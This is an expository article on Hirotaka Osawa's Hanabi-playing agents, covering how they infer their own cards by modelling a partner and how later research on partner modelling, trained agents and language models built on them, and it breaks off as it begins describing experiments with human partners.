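# Hirotaka Osawa's Hanabi agents and theory of mind in cooperative AI

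## Hanabi and the problem of working out one's own cards

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, created by the French designer Antoine Bauza and released in 2010. It won the Spiel des Jahres, the German game of the year award, in 2013. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees every hand but their own. They share one score, and to raise it they have to play cards they cannot see, relying on a small supply of permitted hints and on what they can infer from each other's behaviour.

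Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark for AI research in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). The earliest published work on the game that they knew of was by Hirotaka Osawa, who in 2015 was an assistant professor at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Osawa studies human-agent interaction, or how people relate to robots, conversational programs and other artificial characters. He has been a professor at Keio University since April 2026, according to the university's *Rewriting Unreasonable Reality into "Your Own World"* (2026). In *Solving Hanabi* (2015), he compared human play with several simulated strategies to find out whether a program scores better when it reconstructs its partner's point of view and uses the result to guess its own hand. He also wrote about this work in Japanese that year, in *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi*.

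### Rules and scoring

Osawa studied only the two-player game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours (white, red, blue, yellow and green). Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards, and the other 40 form the draw pile. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Bauza calls the stacks fireworks, which is what the Japanese word *hanabi* means.

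The two players share eight information tokens, and on each turn a player must hint, discard or play. A hint uses one token. The player names one colour or one number and must point to all the partner's cards that match it. In Osawa's example, the partner holds red 1, green 2, green 3, white 2 and white 4. A player who names green must point to the second and third cards, and a player who names 2 must point to the second and fourth. A hint therefore also gives the partner information about the cards that don't match. After the green hint, the partner knows that the other three cards are not green.

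Discarding takes a card out of the game, face up, and recovers one token. A player cannot discard while all eight tokens are available. To play, a player puts a card on the table, with or without knowing what it is. If it is the next card for the stack of its colour, it stays there. Otherwise it is a misplay, and the team loses the card and one of its three lives. After a discard or a play, the player draws a replacement without looking at it. The game ends at the third misplay, when all five stacks are complete, or after each player has taken one last turn once the draw pile is empty. Each card in a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25.

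Under the published rules, a team regains one hint token as a bonus for finishing a stack. Bard and colleagues calculated that, even with this bonus, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the initial tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from finished stacks. That is too few to tell the players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they hope to play, so a team that played only fully identified cards would run out of hints. Osawa left the bonus out for simplicity, which lowers the maximum by four.

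A more awkward difference between studies is how they score games that end on the third misplay. Bauza (2016), in the French rulebook, calls such a game lost. The edition that Baffier and colleagues (2016) reproduce in *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* explicitly gives the players zero points, which researchers call strict scoring. Under partial scoring, the team keeps a point for every card it played successfully before the end. Osawa's Japanese paper uses partial scoring, since the players add up their stacks however the game ended. Osawa and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, acknowledge the official zero and explain that they dropped it for simplicity. Bard and colleagues, who score strictly, noted that much of the earlier research had also used partial scoring.

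The choice of scoring rule can change a study's conclusion. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) scored the same games both ways. Teams of one person and one AI agent averaged 7.2 points under strict scoring and 12.1 under partial scoring, while pairs of rule-based AI agents averaged 10.7 and 11.7. The mixed teams therefore trailed by 3.5 points under strict scoring but led by 0.4 under partial scoring, a lead too small to distinguish from zero. The results differ because the third misplay ended 57% of the mixed teams' games but only 26% of the AI pairs' games.

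Misplays of this kind are most common when partners misread each other. Bard and colleagues thought the scoring rule might matter little when an agent plays with copies of itself, but found that it mattered considerably with unfamiliar partners. The rule also affects how much a team risks with its last life: under partial scoring it can lose only the points it might still have earned, while under strict scoring it can also lose the points it already has. Some later work reports scores under both rules, including *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text. Many of these models lose all three lives, so strict scoring alone would show only zeros for them. Osawa's scores can be compared with later ones only after checking which scoring rule each study used, and preferably how it treated the bonus token.

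### Reading a partner's choice

Suppose a game has just begun and no stack exists yet. Your partner points to your rightmost card and says it is green. You can see no green cards in your partner's hand. What do you know about that card?

Strictly, you know only that the card is one of the ten green cards in the deck. Three of those are 1s, and only a 1 can start a stack, so the card has a three in ten chance of being playable. Playing it would be reckless if you relied only on this literal information, which is what the hints and visible cards imply without considering why your partner acted.

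But your partner has just used one of eight hint tokens to tell you about this card. A partner who tends to point out playable cards had good reason to point this one out if it is a green 1, and much less if it is a green 3 or 4. Osawa uses this hint to illustrate his best strategy, in which the program concludes that the card is probably a green 1 and plays it.

Nothing on the table has changed between the two readings. The second one adds a partner model, an assumption about how the partner chooses actions, and the guess is only as good as that assumption. A different partner might have had the green 5 in mind, the only one in the deck, and wanted to stop you from throwing it away. (Naming the number would have been a clearer way to do that, which is itself an argument about the partner's reasoning.)

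Players can also learn from hints that a partner could have given but did not. Bard and colleagues describe a player who holds a playable red 1 and a yellow 1 that is useless because a yellow 1 has already been played. A hint about 1s would point to both cards. If the teammate names red instead, the player can infer that the red card is playable, and may also suspect that one of the other cards is a useless 1.

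A patient player can still learn a good deal from the literal content of hints, and any cleverer method has to improve on that. Fukushima and colleagues work through a case from the middle of a game. Earlier hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. One copy each of red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 is visible in the partner's hand or among the discards. Subtracting these and the cards on the stacks leaves eight cards that the unknown one could be: two copies of blue 4 and one each of red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s would fit on a stack, so the chance of a misplay is five in eight. A program can do this arithmetic exactly and never forget a card, but it can't work out from the arithmetic why the partner gave those hints.

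### Why Osawa chose the game

Osawa came to Hanabi through psychology. He wrote in the Japanese paper that estimating one's own state from the behaviour of others is one of the hardest tasks in social intelligence. He connected this with the "blind self", a term from the Johari window, a grid that the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised to sort facts about a person by who knows them. The blind self covers what other people can see about a person but the person cannot. Osawa treated recognition of this blind self as a mark of human development and wanted a task in which a program would have to do something similar.

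A hand of Hanabi cards fits the description closely. The partner sees it, the owner does not, and the partner's reactions to it are the owner's best evidence. In both cases, the knowledge comes through somebody else's point of view. The likeness is limited, because someone who learns from other people's faces that they talk too much has found out something about their own character, while a program that works out that it holds the green 1 has only identified a hidden card from a short list of possibilities.

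Osawa also had practical reasons for choosing Hanabi. In many cooperative games, one experienced player can gather all the information, tell the others what to do and effectively play alone. Game designers call this the alpha player problem. Hanabi largely prevents it because players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and giving a hint uses up a token. The limit on hints also rules out what economists call "cheap talk", messages that can be sent freely. And since a hint consists of a colour or a number, a program doesn't have to process natural language. Osawa valued this because it let him study how one agent models another without the difficulties of language.

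People playing Hanabi in person can communicate through more than the game's formal hints. Bauza invites players to set their own rules about communication, and gives "I still don't know anything about my hand" as an example of a remark a group might allow. Players also reveal information through where they look and how long they take to decide. A simulation between two programs includes none of these signals unless someone builds them in.

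Most of the games AI research had concentrated on lack this combination. In chess both players see the whole board, and Osawa pointed out that a program can win without guessing what its opponent intends. Poker has hidden cards, but players know their own hands and conceal them from their opponents. Osawa presented *Solving Hanabi* at AAAI's workshop on Computer Poker and Imperfect Information, which also included papers on Texas hold'em and bridge bidding. He was also building programs for Werewolf, a party game in which players talk to find the hidden enemies among them, and he expected that modelling other players would help there too.

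Hanabi also differs from these competitive games in how much an equilibrium helps a player. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Playing its part of any equilibrium guarantees the program at least a certain result against any opponent. Bard and colleagues explain that this fails in Hanabi because a strategy's value depends on the teammates' strategies. Their extreme case is a team whose members never hint on purpose and ignore every hint they receive. This is also an equilibrium, because a single player who starts to give helpful hints gains nothing if the others ignore them.

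### Theory of mind, conventions and kinds of partner

Theory of mind is reasoning about what others see, believe and intend to explain or predict what they do. Bard and colleagues illustrate it with a driver who comes up behind stopped cars. The driver cannot see the crossing but infers from the stopped cars that a pedestrian is there. The green 1 works the same way, because somebody with a better view acts and others can infer from the action what that person saw. In the abstract of *Solving Hanabi*, Osawa wrote of "human reflective intelligence". Keio University now describes his Hanabi research as an attempt to give AI a theory of mind.

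People seem to reason this way from the start. Bard and colleagues report that beginners point out playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards they have only half identified. They offer this as an observation rather than an experimental result, and they admit that the role of theory of mind is hard to quantify.

A convention is a shared rule that gives an action meaning beyond its literal content, and it can produce the same behaviour with less thought. Some conventions follow from common sense, such as the rule that a card somebody has just pointed out is playable. Others are arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair of agents for whom the hint "blue" means "play your first card from the left". This works well between those two agents, but a newcomer has no way to guess it. Inference and convention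 also overlap in practice, because guides by experienced players often justify a convention by what each player should conclude about the others' intentions. When an agent plays the green 1 correctly, an onlooker cannot tell from that one move whether it reasoned about its partner or followed a rule.

The choice of partners helps to separate the two. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself or with agents it trained with. These partners automatically share its conventions, however odd, and a copy that models its partner on itself is correct. In ad hoc play, an agent plays with programs or people whose strategy nobody agreed on or trained for in advance. Its model of its partner can then be wrong, even if it scores highly in self-play.

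Cooperative AI studies how AI systems can work well with other agents, especially people. Its basic difficulty is that the best action usually depends on what the others will do, and they may act on private knowledge, change their behaviour, or leave little time to get to know them. The field also studies parties whose interests partly conflict. Hanabi is no use for studying such conflicts because its players share a single score and gain nothing by deceiving a partner, though they can still misunderstand each other.

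## How Osawa's 2015 agents work and how they scored with copies of themselves

In 2015, Osawa compared five strategies in simulated games where both players used the same strategy. A full-information strategy and a random one served as the upper and lower reference points. The other three were rule-based agents that took increasing account of the partner. The internal-state agent stores only the hints it has received, the outer-state agent also stores the hints it has given, and the self-recognition agent also infers information about its own cards from its partner's last action.

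### From open cards to remembered hints

In the full-information strategy, both players break the rules by knowing both hands, so a hint serves only to pass the turn. A player who holds a playable card plays it. If only the partner holds one, the player gives a hint and lets the partner play. If neither does, the player discards a useless card, failing that a card with another copy still in the game, and failing that the highest number in the hand. Osawa wrote that no strategy could beat this one without access to the draw pile. That is probably too strong, since the discard rule is only a rule of thumb. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) cite 24.9 points as the best known score with open hands. Osawa's strategy scored 24.6, which is close enough that either figure can serve as a ceiling, and his missing bonus token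 may explain some of the difference.

The random strategy uses none of the available information. On each turn, it gives a hint with 30% probability, discards a random card with 40% probability and plays a random card with 30% probability.

Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the internal-state agent and list its rules in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*. It plays a card if it is certain that the card is playable, and otherwise discards a card if it is certain that the card is useless. If it can do neither, it tells its partner a random fact about a playable card, or about any card if the partner has no playable one. If it cannot give a hint either, it discards a card at random. The agent's weakness is that it keeps no record of what its partner already knows, so it can waste tokens by repeating hints. For example, if the partner holds a playable red 1 and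 already knows that the card is red, the agent may well say "red" again.

The outer-state agent does keep a record. It goes through these rules in order and acts on the first one that applies:

1. Play a card that is certain to fit on a stack.
2. Discard a card that is certain to be useless.
3. If the partner holds a playable card, name its colour or its number, choosing something the partner does not yet know.
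4. If the partner holds no playable card, pick at random a card the partner lacks information about, and name its colour or number.
5. If no hint tokens remain, discard a card at random.

An agent can be certain that a card is playable or useless without knowing exactly which card it is. On an empty table any 1 is playable, whatever its colour, and once all five stacks have started, any 1 is useless. A green 5 becomes useless when both green 4s are in the discard pile.

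Neither the internal-state agent nor the outer-state agent ever plays a card without proof that it fits, so neither can misplay. Their scores would be the same under strict and partial scoring. Because of this caution, a playable card often stays in the hand after a colour hint until another hint gives its number. Self-recognition can save that extra hint.

### Guessing a hand from the partner's last action

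The self-recognition agent starts with rules 1 to 3 above. When it gets to rule 4, because its partner holds no playable card, it first tries to work out its own hand:

1. It lists every hand it could be holding, given the hints and the visible cards.
2. It restores the table to the state it was in one turn earlier, before the partner acted.
3. For each possible hand, it runs its own decision rules from the partner's seat and notes what the partner would have done.
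4. It deletes every hand for which this simulated action differs from the real one.
5. For each position in the hand, it counts how often each card occurs among the hands that remain. If the most common card occurs more than 2.5 times as often as the runner-up, the agent assumes that it holds that card.

The agent then applies its ordinary rules to the guess and plays the card if the guessed card would be playable. If no position passes the test, it falls back on the outer-state rules.

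In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba connect the idea to the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in conversation expect each other's remarks to be relevant and clear. In Hanabi, a partner who could have given a better hint would presumably have given it.

The same reasoning works for discards. In *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, Osawa and colleagues describe an agent that knows it has a green card. The green stack is at 1, and the agent's partner has just discarded. The card can't be the green 2, because the partner would have pointed it out instead of discarding. It can't be a green 1 either, because in that later version the partner also points out useless cards. A green 3 remains possible, since the partner had no reason to mention it.

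All this is a simple form of Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. For a possible hand *h* and an observed action *a*:

P(*h* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*)

P(*h*) is the probability of the hand before the partner acted. P(*a* | *h*), which comes from the partner model, is the probability that a partner who saw that hand would act this way. In the simplest reading of Osawa's method, P(*a* | *h*) is 1 if the rules allow the action and 0 if they forbid it. A 0 removes the hand from the list, and a 1 leaves its weight unchanged. Foerster and colleagues later used the same kind of filter in an agent that learns its strategy, and they described this filtering as closely related to the theory of mind reasoning that people routinely do.

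### The green hint in numbers

In the opening hint from earlier, no stack exists yet, and your partner has used the first turn to tell you that your rightmost card is your only green card. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore the cards you can see in your partner's hand. Your rightmost card is then one of the ten green cards, and your other four come from the 40 cards of other colours.

Suppose it is a green 1. A partner who follows the outer-state rules and sees a playable card names its colour or number, so they could say "green" whatever your other cards are. There are three green 1s and C(40,4) = 91,390 ways to draw the other four cards from 40, so there are 3 × 91,390 = 274,170 such hands.

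If the card is a green 2, your partner would have said "green" only if your hand contained no 1, because any 1 would have been playable and the hint would have been about that card. Twelve of the 40 non-green cards are 1s, which leaves 28 cards for the other four positions. Since there are two green 2s, this gives 2 × C(28,4) = 2 × 20,475 = 40,950 hands.

| Rightmost card | Hands that fit the literal information | Hands left after simulating the partner | Share before | Share after |
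|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green 1 | 274,170 | 274,170 | 30% | 66% |
| Green 2 | 182,780 | 40,950 | 20% | 10% |
| Green 3 | 182,780 | 40,950 | 20% | 10% |
| Green 4 | 182,780 | 40,950 | 20% | 10% |
| Green 5 | 91,390 | 20,475 | 10% | 5% |

Green 1 now occurs 6.7 times as often as the next most common possibility. This exceeds the threshold of 2.5, so the agent plays the card.

The improvement depends entirely on the partner's preference for pointing out playable cards. Fukushima and colleagues proved that the literal probabilities are exact if a partner always picks one of your cards at random and names its colour or number. The green hint from such a partner would leave the chance of a green 1 at 30%.

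Osawa doesn't specify how the agent counts duplicate cards. The figures above treat the three green 1s as separate cards, which matches how a shuffled deck behaves and how Fukushima and colleagues count. An agent could instead count each distinct arrangement of colours and numbers once, however many copies of the cards exist. It would then find 150,136 hands with a green 1 and 59,196 with a green 2. The ratio would be 2.54, which barely passes the test, and green 1 would account for only 39% of the remaining hands.

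Osawa also doesn't explain how the agent weighs the partner's random choices. A partner who sees a green 1 and no other playable card chooses between "green" and "1", so if both are equally likely, the chance of a green hint is one in two. A partner who sees nothing playable first picks one of five cards and then chooses between colour and number, so the chance of that hint is one in ten. If the agent took these probabilities into account, including the cases where the partner could have hinted at any of several 1s, the chance of a green 1 would rise from 66% to 84%. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses this fuller kind of update, which weights each possibility by how likely the partner would have been to act as it did if that possibility were true.

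Because of the order of its rules, the agent tries to guess its own hand only when its partner has no playable card. On an empty table, any 1 is playable and about 85% of five-card hands contain one, so in most games the agent would answer the opening green hint with a hint of its own. By the agent's next turn, the partner has acted again, and the agent looks back only at that latest action. It still remembers that the card is green, but it no longer tries to infer why the partner gave the hint.

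Another flaw is that the threshold can make the agent hold on to a card it should probably play. The agent can play a card safely if it knows that the card fits, even if it doesn't know which card it is. For example, a card might almost certainly be either the red 2 or the blue 2, both of which would fit. If the two are about equally common among the remaining hands, neither passes the threshold, so the agent makes no guess and doesn't play the card. Osawa chose 2.5 because it gave the highest scores in preliminary simulations. For the 2021 study, he and his colleagues lowered it to 1.8, again by trial.

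### The scores

Osawa simulated 100 games with each strategy. His Japanese paper leaves out the internal-state agent, but Walton-Rivers and colleagues reprint its original score.

| Strategy | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 24.6 | 1.10 |
| Random | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| Internal-state | 10.97 | 1.94 |
| Outer-state | 14.53 | 2.24 |
| Self-recognition | 15.85 | 2.26 |

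The largest gain between the rule-based agents, 3.56 points, came from remembering what the partner already knows, which involves no reasoning about why the partner acted. Guessing one's own hand from the partner's behaviour added 1.32 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

That smaller gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 games on each side, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.9 points, and Osawa found statistically significant differences between all four strategies in his Japanese paper. But the gain is modest: if scores are roughly normally distributed, a self-recognition pair would outscore an outer-state pair in about two games out of three. It also closes only 13% of the gap between the outer-state agent and the full-information strategy.

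The self-recognition agent's 1.32-point lead might disappear under strict scoring, which gives zero to any game that ends on a third misplay. This agent can misplay, while the other two rule-based agents can't. Osawa doesn't report how many of its games ended that way. If one in twelve did, and those games had reached an average score by then, strict scoring would have erased the lead.

Osawa ran simulations with both two-card and five-card hands, but printed only one set of means. These appear to come from the five-card game, because *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2018) includes the 15.85 in a table restricted to standard hand sizes. The two-player results also don't show how the method would work with more players, when an agent would have several partners to simulate.

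Computing power was also a constraint, which is why Osawa had the agent look back only one turn. Lerer and colleagues put the number of possibilities at the start of a two-player game at nearly 10 million. Even after the green hint, about 750,000 arrangements of the hand remain, and the agent has to simulate its partner's choice for each. Eger and colleagues judged this too slow for a live game with a person and looked for a shortcut.

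The comparison with people is the weakest part of the evidence. Osawa collected 20 games between human players and wrote in the abstract of the Japanese paper that the simulated scores were close to the human average, but he doesn't give that average or describe the players there. Eger and colleagues knew of no research on how people score in a first game with an unfamiliar partner, but expected 15 to 20 points based on their own experience. By that estimate, the self-recognition agent plays about as well as a weak pair of first-time partners.

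All the simulated scores also come from games with a copy, which is the easiest possible test of a partner model. Osawa and colleagues later explained that they had assumed the same algorithm on both sides so that the agent would make no error in modelling its partner. Strictly, a small error remains, because a self-recognition partner sometimes acts on a guess of its own. To predict this, the agent would have to simulate its partner's simulation of the turn before, and so on back to the start of the game. Osawa stopped after one turn, so the simulated partner is presumably a slightly simpler player than the real one. Lerer and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that search for improvements on an agreed strategy. When more than one agent searched while assuming that the others were following the agreed strategy, their beliefs about the hidden cards were wrong and they played badly.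 Osawa's agents did better, probably because a copy follows the simple rules on most turns.

A partner with different habits could do much more damage. For example, a partner might say "green" to protect the agent's green 5 when the agent also holds a red 1. By the agent's rules, a partner who saw the red 1 would have pointed it out. The agent would therefore rule out the hand it actually holds, conclude that the green card is probably a 1, and play it. The team would lose a life and the green 5.

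## What later work with computer players took from the paper

Later researchers paired Osawa's two cautious agents, which never play a card on a guess, with unfamiliar partners. They rarely used the self-recognition agent, which could misread a partner, though they continued to cite its result.

### Which agents survived

Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, summarised *Solving Hanabi* in one sentence, reporting that strategies that tried to recognise the other player's intentions did better than a set of static ones. They did not test any of Osawa's agents. They wanted to compare their trained agents with the strongest hand-written programs, and by 2019 two of those programs averaged over 22 points in two-player games under strict scoring. Osawa's best agent had averaged 15.85, with partial scoring and no bonus token.

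Walton-Rivers and colleagues had also described Osawa's result in 2017. They rebuilt the internal-state and outer-state agents but not the self-recognition agent. Over 100 two-player games each, their versions averaged 10.12 and 13.83 points, below Osawa's 10.97 and 14.53, even though their rules included the bonus token.

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, rebuilt the same agents in another programming language. Their outer-state agent averaged 13.78 points, while an older version averaged 14.56. They explained that a short rule leaves many details open. "Play a safe card", for example, may or may not cover a card the agent can identify only by elimination. These details shifted the outer-state score by about 0.8 points, more than half of what self-recognition added in 2015. This makes it risky to compare Osawa's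 15.85 with a score from somebody else's program, but it doesn't undermine his own comparison, since he ran all his agents himself.

Walton-Rivers and colleagues then tested eleven agents in mixed teams. There were seven kinds of partner, including one that moved at random and one, called Flawed, that would play a card with only a 25% chance of fitting. Each agent played 11,200 games in teams of two to five. The outer-state agent, which they called Outer, averaged 10.2 points under partial scoring, and the best agent, Piers, averaged 11.18. Like Outer, Piers relies on literal information, but it will play a card with at least a 60% chance of fitting while the team has more than one life left.

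The same experiment included a direct test of partner models. One search program considered every legal move its partners might make, and it averaged 5.9 points. Walton-Rivers and colleagues gave a second version a copy of each partner's rules, which nearly doubled the average to 10.74. This version didn't have to work out the rules itself, and it used them to predict its partners' next moves, whereas Osawa's agent uses its model to explain the last move. The second version also did badly with a single partner, averaging 8.36 points while Outer averaged 10.55.

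The self-recognition agent even disappeared from descriptions of Osawa's work. In 2018, Canaan and colleagues correctly wrote that his best agent combined a list of rules with a search for earlier states consistent with the partner's last action. In 2020, they described his best agent as one that plays safe cards, discards useless ones and hints at playable ones without repeating itself, which is the outer-state agent. By then they were working with the agents that Walton-Rivers and colleagues had rebuilt, which may explain the change.

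In 2018 they had also written a rule that needs much less computation than Osawa's inference and can substitute for it. Under this rule, an agent tries to play whichever of the cards its partner has just pointed out is most likely to fit. The agent can play the opening green 1 this way without simulating another player.

The original method is still available in Markus Eger's public Hanabi program, which includes all three of Osawa's rule-based agents and lets people play with its agents in a web browser. However, Eger and colleagues used the outer-state agent as the baseline in their own experiment with people. None of these studies reports how well the self-recognition agent plays with a program unlike itself.

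### Trained agents and unfamiliar partners

Bard and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games and gradually adjusts its strategy to score higher. In two-player self-play, their agent ACHA averaged 22.73 points after 20 billion turns of training. A second agent, Rainbow, averaged 20.64 points after 100 million turns.

They then took ten ACHA agents from separate training runs, added the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored practically zero with every partner but themselves. The training runs had produced incompatible conventions. In one, a colour hint meant the partner could probably discard their fourth card, while in another, the choice of colour indicated which card the partner should play.

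The closest relative of Osawa's agent in that study was SmartBot, a hand-written program that interprets its partners' moves on the assumption that they are SmartBots too. With a different partner, it can conclude that one of its cards cannot be any possible card. SmartBot crashed in every game with ACHA, and after simple repairs it still scored zero. The trial was brief, and ACHA's conventions were about as different from SmartBot's as they could be, so the result shows the worst case. Osawa's agent would presumably not crash, because it can fall back on its literal rules, but it could still misplay on a wrong guess.

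Rainbow looked more promising, because separate training runs had produced nearly the same strategy. Canaan and colleagues trained five Rainbow agents to test whether they could also play with rule-based partners. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games per pair, under strict scoring. Ranges cover the scores of the different Rainbow agents.

| Pair | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outer and Outer | 13.79 |
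| Outer and Piers | 15.65 |
| Piers and Piers | 16.92 |
| Two separately trained Rainbow agents | 18.30 to 19.33 |
| Rainbow and Piers | 7.71 to 8.83 |
| Rainbow and Outer | 4.28 to 7.05 |

Outer did better with Piers than with a copy of itself, but did badly with Rainbow. Since Outer never misplays, Rainbow must have lost the lives in their games together. This is probably because Rainbow agents tend to use number hints to mean that the newest card is playable, while Outer also gives hints about cards that aren't playable.

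Training with Outer didn't solve the problem. A Rainbow agent that had trained only with Outer averaged 8.42 points with Outer, but 0.37 with a copy of itself. Canaan and colleagues suggested a reason. Outer favors hints about playable cards, so Rainbow may learn to treat every hint as a sign that a card is playable. But Outer never acts on a partly identified card, so Rainbow can give misleading hints during training without losing points. Two agents with both habits would quickly ruin the game by acting on each other's misleading hints.

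### Whose strategy explains a past action

Osawa's agent interprets its partner's moves by assuming that the partner uses the same strategy it does. Other methods get the strategy they assume for the partner from other sources, so they differ in which partners they fail with.

Later in 2015, Cox and colleagues published a method for five players based on puzzles in which people work out the colour of their own hat from everyone else's. The players agree on a code that turns any hand into a number from 0 to 7, each standing for an instruction such as "play your first card". The player giving a hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands, divides by 8 and takes the remainder. The player then conveys the remainder by choosing one of eight kinds of hint, since a hint can go to any of four people and name either a colour or a number.

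Suppose the four hands have the numbers 3, 6, 0 and 5. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. The player whose hand is 3 sees the other three hands, which add up to 11 and leave a remainder of 3. Subtracting this from 6 gives 3, the player's own instruction. The other three players do the same with the hands they see, so all four get their instructions from a single hint.

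Teams using this method averaged 24.68 points. Players don't have to reason about anyone's intentions, but they all have to know the code. The method also loses its main advantage in two-player games, for which Foerster and colleagues cite an average of 17.8 points with codes of this type.

Walton-Rivers and colleagues considered a hat-guessing agent for their mixed teams, but their search program couldn't model it. Predicting the agent's next hint required knowing the program's own hand, which the agent could see but the program couldn't. Osawa's agent can't see its own hand either, so it runs the prediction once for every hand it could hold.

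The Bayesian Action Decoder, a learning agent by Foerster and colleagues, filters hands much as Osawa's agent does. It relies on a strategy that all the players know, and the players also share the random numbers behind each other's choices. Every player calculates the same probabilities for all the hidden cards, using only the strategy, the moves played and other information that everyone has. Because the players already agree on these probabilities, they avoid the regress that Osawa cut off after one turn. The agent also carries the probabilities forward from turn to turn, and it estimates them from a sample of up to 20,000 hands instead of checking every possibility.

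Foerster and colleagues' Bayesian Action Decoder averaged 24.17 points in two-player games under partial scoring. They called Osawa's approach "similar in spirit" but noted that he wrote his rules by hand and that his scores were about eight points lower. They also trained two networks that did not reason explicitly about partners' actions, and these averaged 23.62 and 23.92. The explicit reasoning therefore added 0.25 to 0.55 points, and learning a good strategy accounts for nearly all the rest of the gap.

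Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed strategy had produced them, whoever made them. At the first level, that strategy is random play, so the agent can infer little beyond the literal information. A second-level agent interprets past moves as if a first-level agent had made them, and so on for further levels. Because every training run starts from the same random player, agents from separate runs are much less likely to develop private codes.

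This choice can reverse how an agent interprets the opening green hint. Osawa's agent infers that the card is probably a 1. A second-level agent might infer that it probably isn't, because it models a partner who expects hints to be taken literally. For a literal reader, "this is a 1" is a much better hint than "this is green", since any 1 is playable at the start. A partner who said "green" was therefore probably looking at a card that wasn't a 1.

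An agent can also consider several strategies at once. James Goodman's program won both tracks of a 2018 Hanabi competition. In the track for mixed teams, it estimated which of a set of known strategies its partners were using. This approach handles partners with different habits, as long as their strategies resemble one in the set. Bard and colleagues doubted that the program would do as well with agents built from unfamiliar rules.

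### What it takes to know how a partner thinks

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) used formal logic to work out what players must know about each other to make such inferences. They analysed a simplified *finesse*, an advanced Hanabi move, in a game with three players and no colours. Player A sees that B holds a 1 and C holds a 2, but tells C about the 2 instead of telling B about the 1. B wonders why A would point out a card that can't be played yet, concludes that B must hold the missing 1, and plays it. C can then play the 2, so a single hint leads to two plays.

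For this to work, B has to know that A's strategy is to point out C's 2 only if B holds a 1. Otherwise, as far as B can tell, A might have given the same hint anyway, so B learns nothing from it. A can safely rely on B making the inference only if A knows that B knows the strategy.

Osawa's agent meets only the requirement on B. It interprets its partner's moves by assuming the partner follows a particular strategy, but when it gives a hint, it doesn't work out what the partner will conclude. It can therefore infer an implied message but never plans one, so it cannot carry out a finesse.

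In this logic, knowing a partner's strategy requires being right about it. Osawa's agent can count on being right only when its partner is a copy of itself. Players unfamiliar with each other would first have to agree on a strategy or learn each other's by observation. Bard and colleagues proposed a test of learning by observation, in which an agent watches ten games between its future teammates before joining them.

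### Language models

Language models play Hanabi without a partner model that someone has written for them or that they have learned through Hanabi self-play. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them in teams of two to five, with ten games per team size and partial scoring. With the most helpful instructions, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points in self-play. Osawa's agent scored roughly the same with its copy in 2015, though the team sizes and the bonus token differ. The paper gives a range of about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. All 17 models date from January 2026 or earlier, so these scores don't describe the strongest models at the end of 2026.

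When the prompt left out what the other players already knew about their cards, the models gave redundant hints, as Osawa's internal-state agent had. They also had trouble keeping track of literal information. When one version of the test made them keep their own notes on what each player could deduce, instead of receiving the deductions from the game software, the average score fell by about 1.2 points for OpenAI's o3 and by about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

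Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model on o3's ratings of possible moves, which raised its Hanabi score by 7.5 points. The training seemed to help in another cooperative game, where ten copies of a model must choose numbers that add up to a hidden target without seeing each other's choices. The success rate rose from about 61% to 72%.

To test ad hoc play, they combined one Grok 3 Mini with one to four copies of o4-mini. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. Even when Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns, it added about 1.7 points. The mixed teams did not collapse as Bard and colleagues saw with ACHA, perhaps because both models had learned from human writing and interpreted hints in broadly similar ways. But they tested only one pair of models, and strict scoring might have shown more damage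 from mixing them.

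## Experiments with human partners

In 2015 Osawa compared his agents' scores with those from games between people, but nobody played with the agents themselves. He and three colleagues at Tsukuba had people play with agents in *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, where they called the self-recognition method "self-estimation".

### How well the agent read people

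The researchers recruited twelve students, all men in their twenties, who had never played Hanabi. Each student played six games: two with the self-estimation agent, two with a rule-based agent that never guesses, and two with another student in a different room. The rule-based agent was the outer-state agent from 2015 with a few changes. For example, it pointed out useless cards as well as playable ones. After each game, the students answered twelve questions about their partner and the game on a seven-point scale. The researchers had to drop one of the 24 games with the self-estimation agent.

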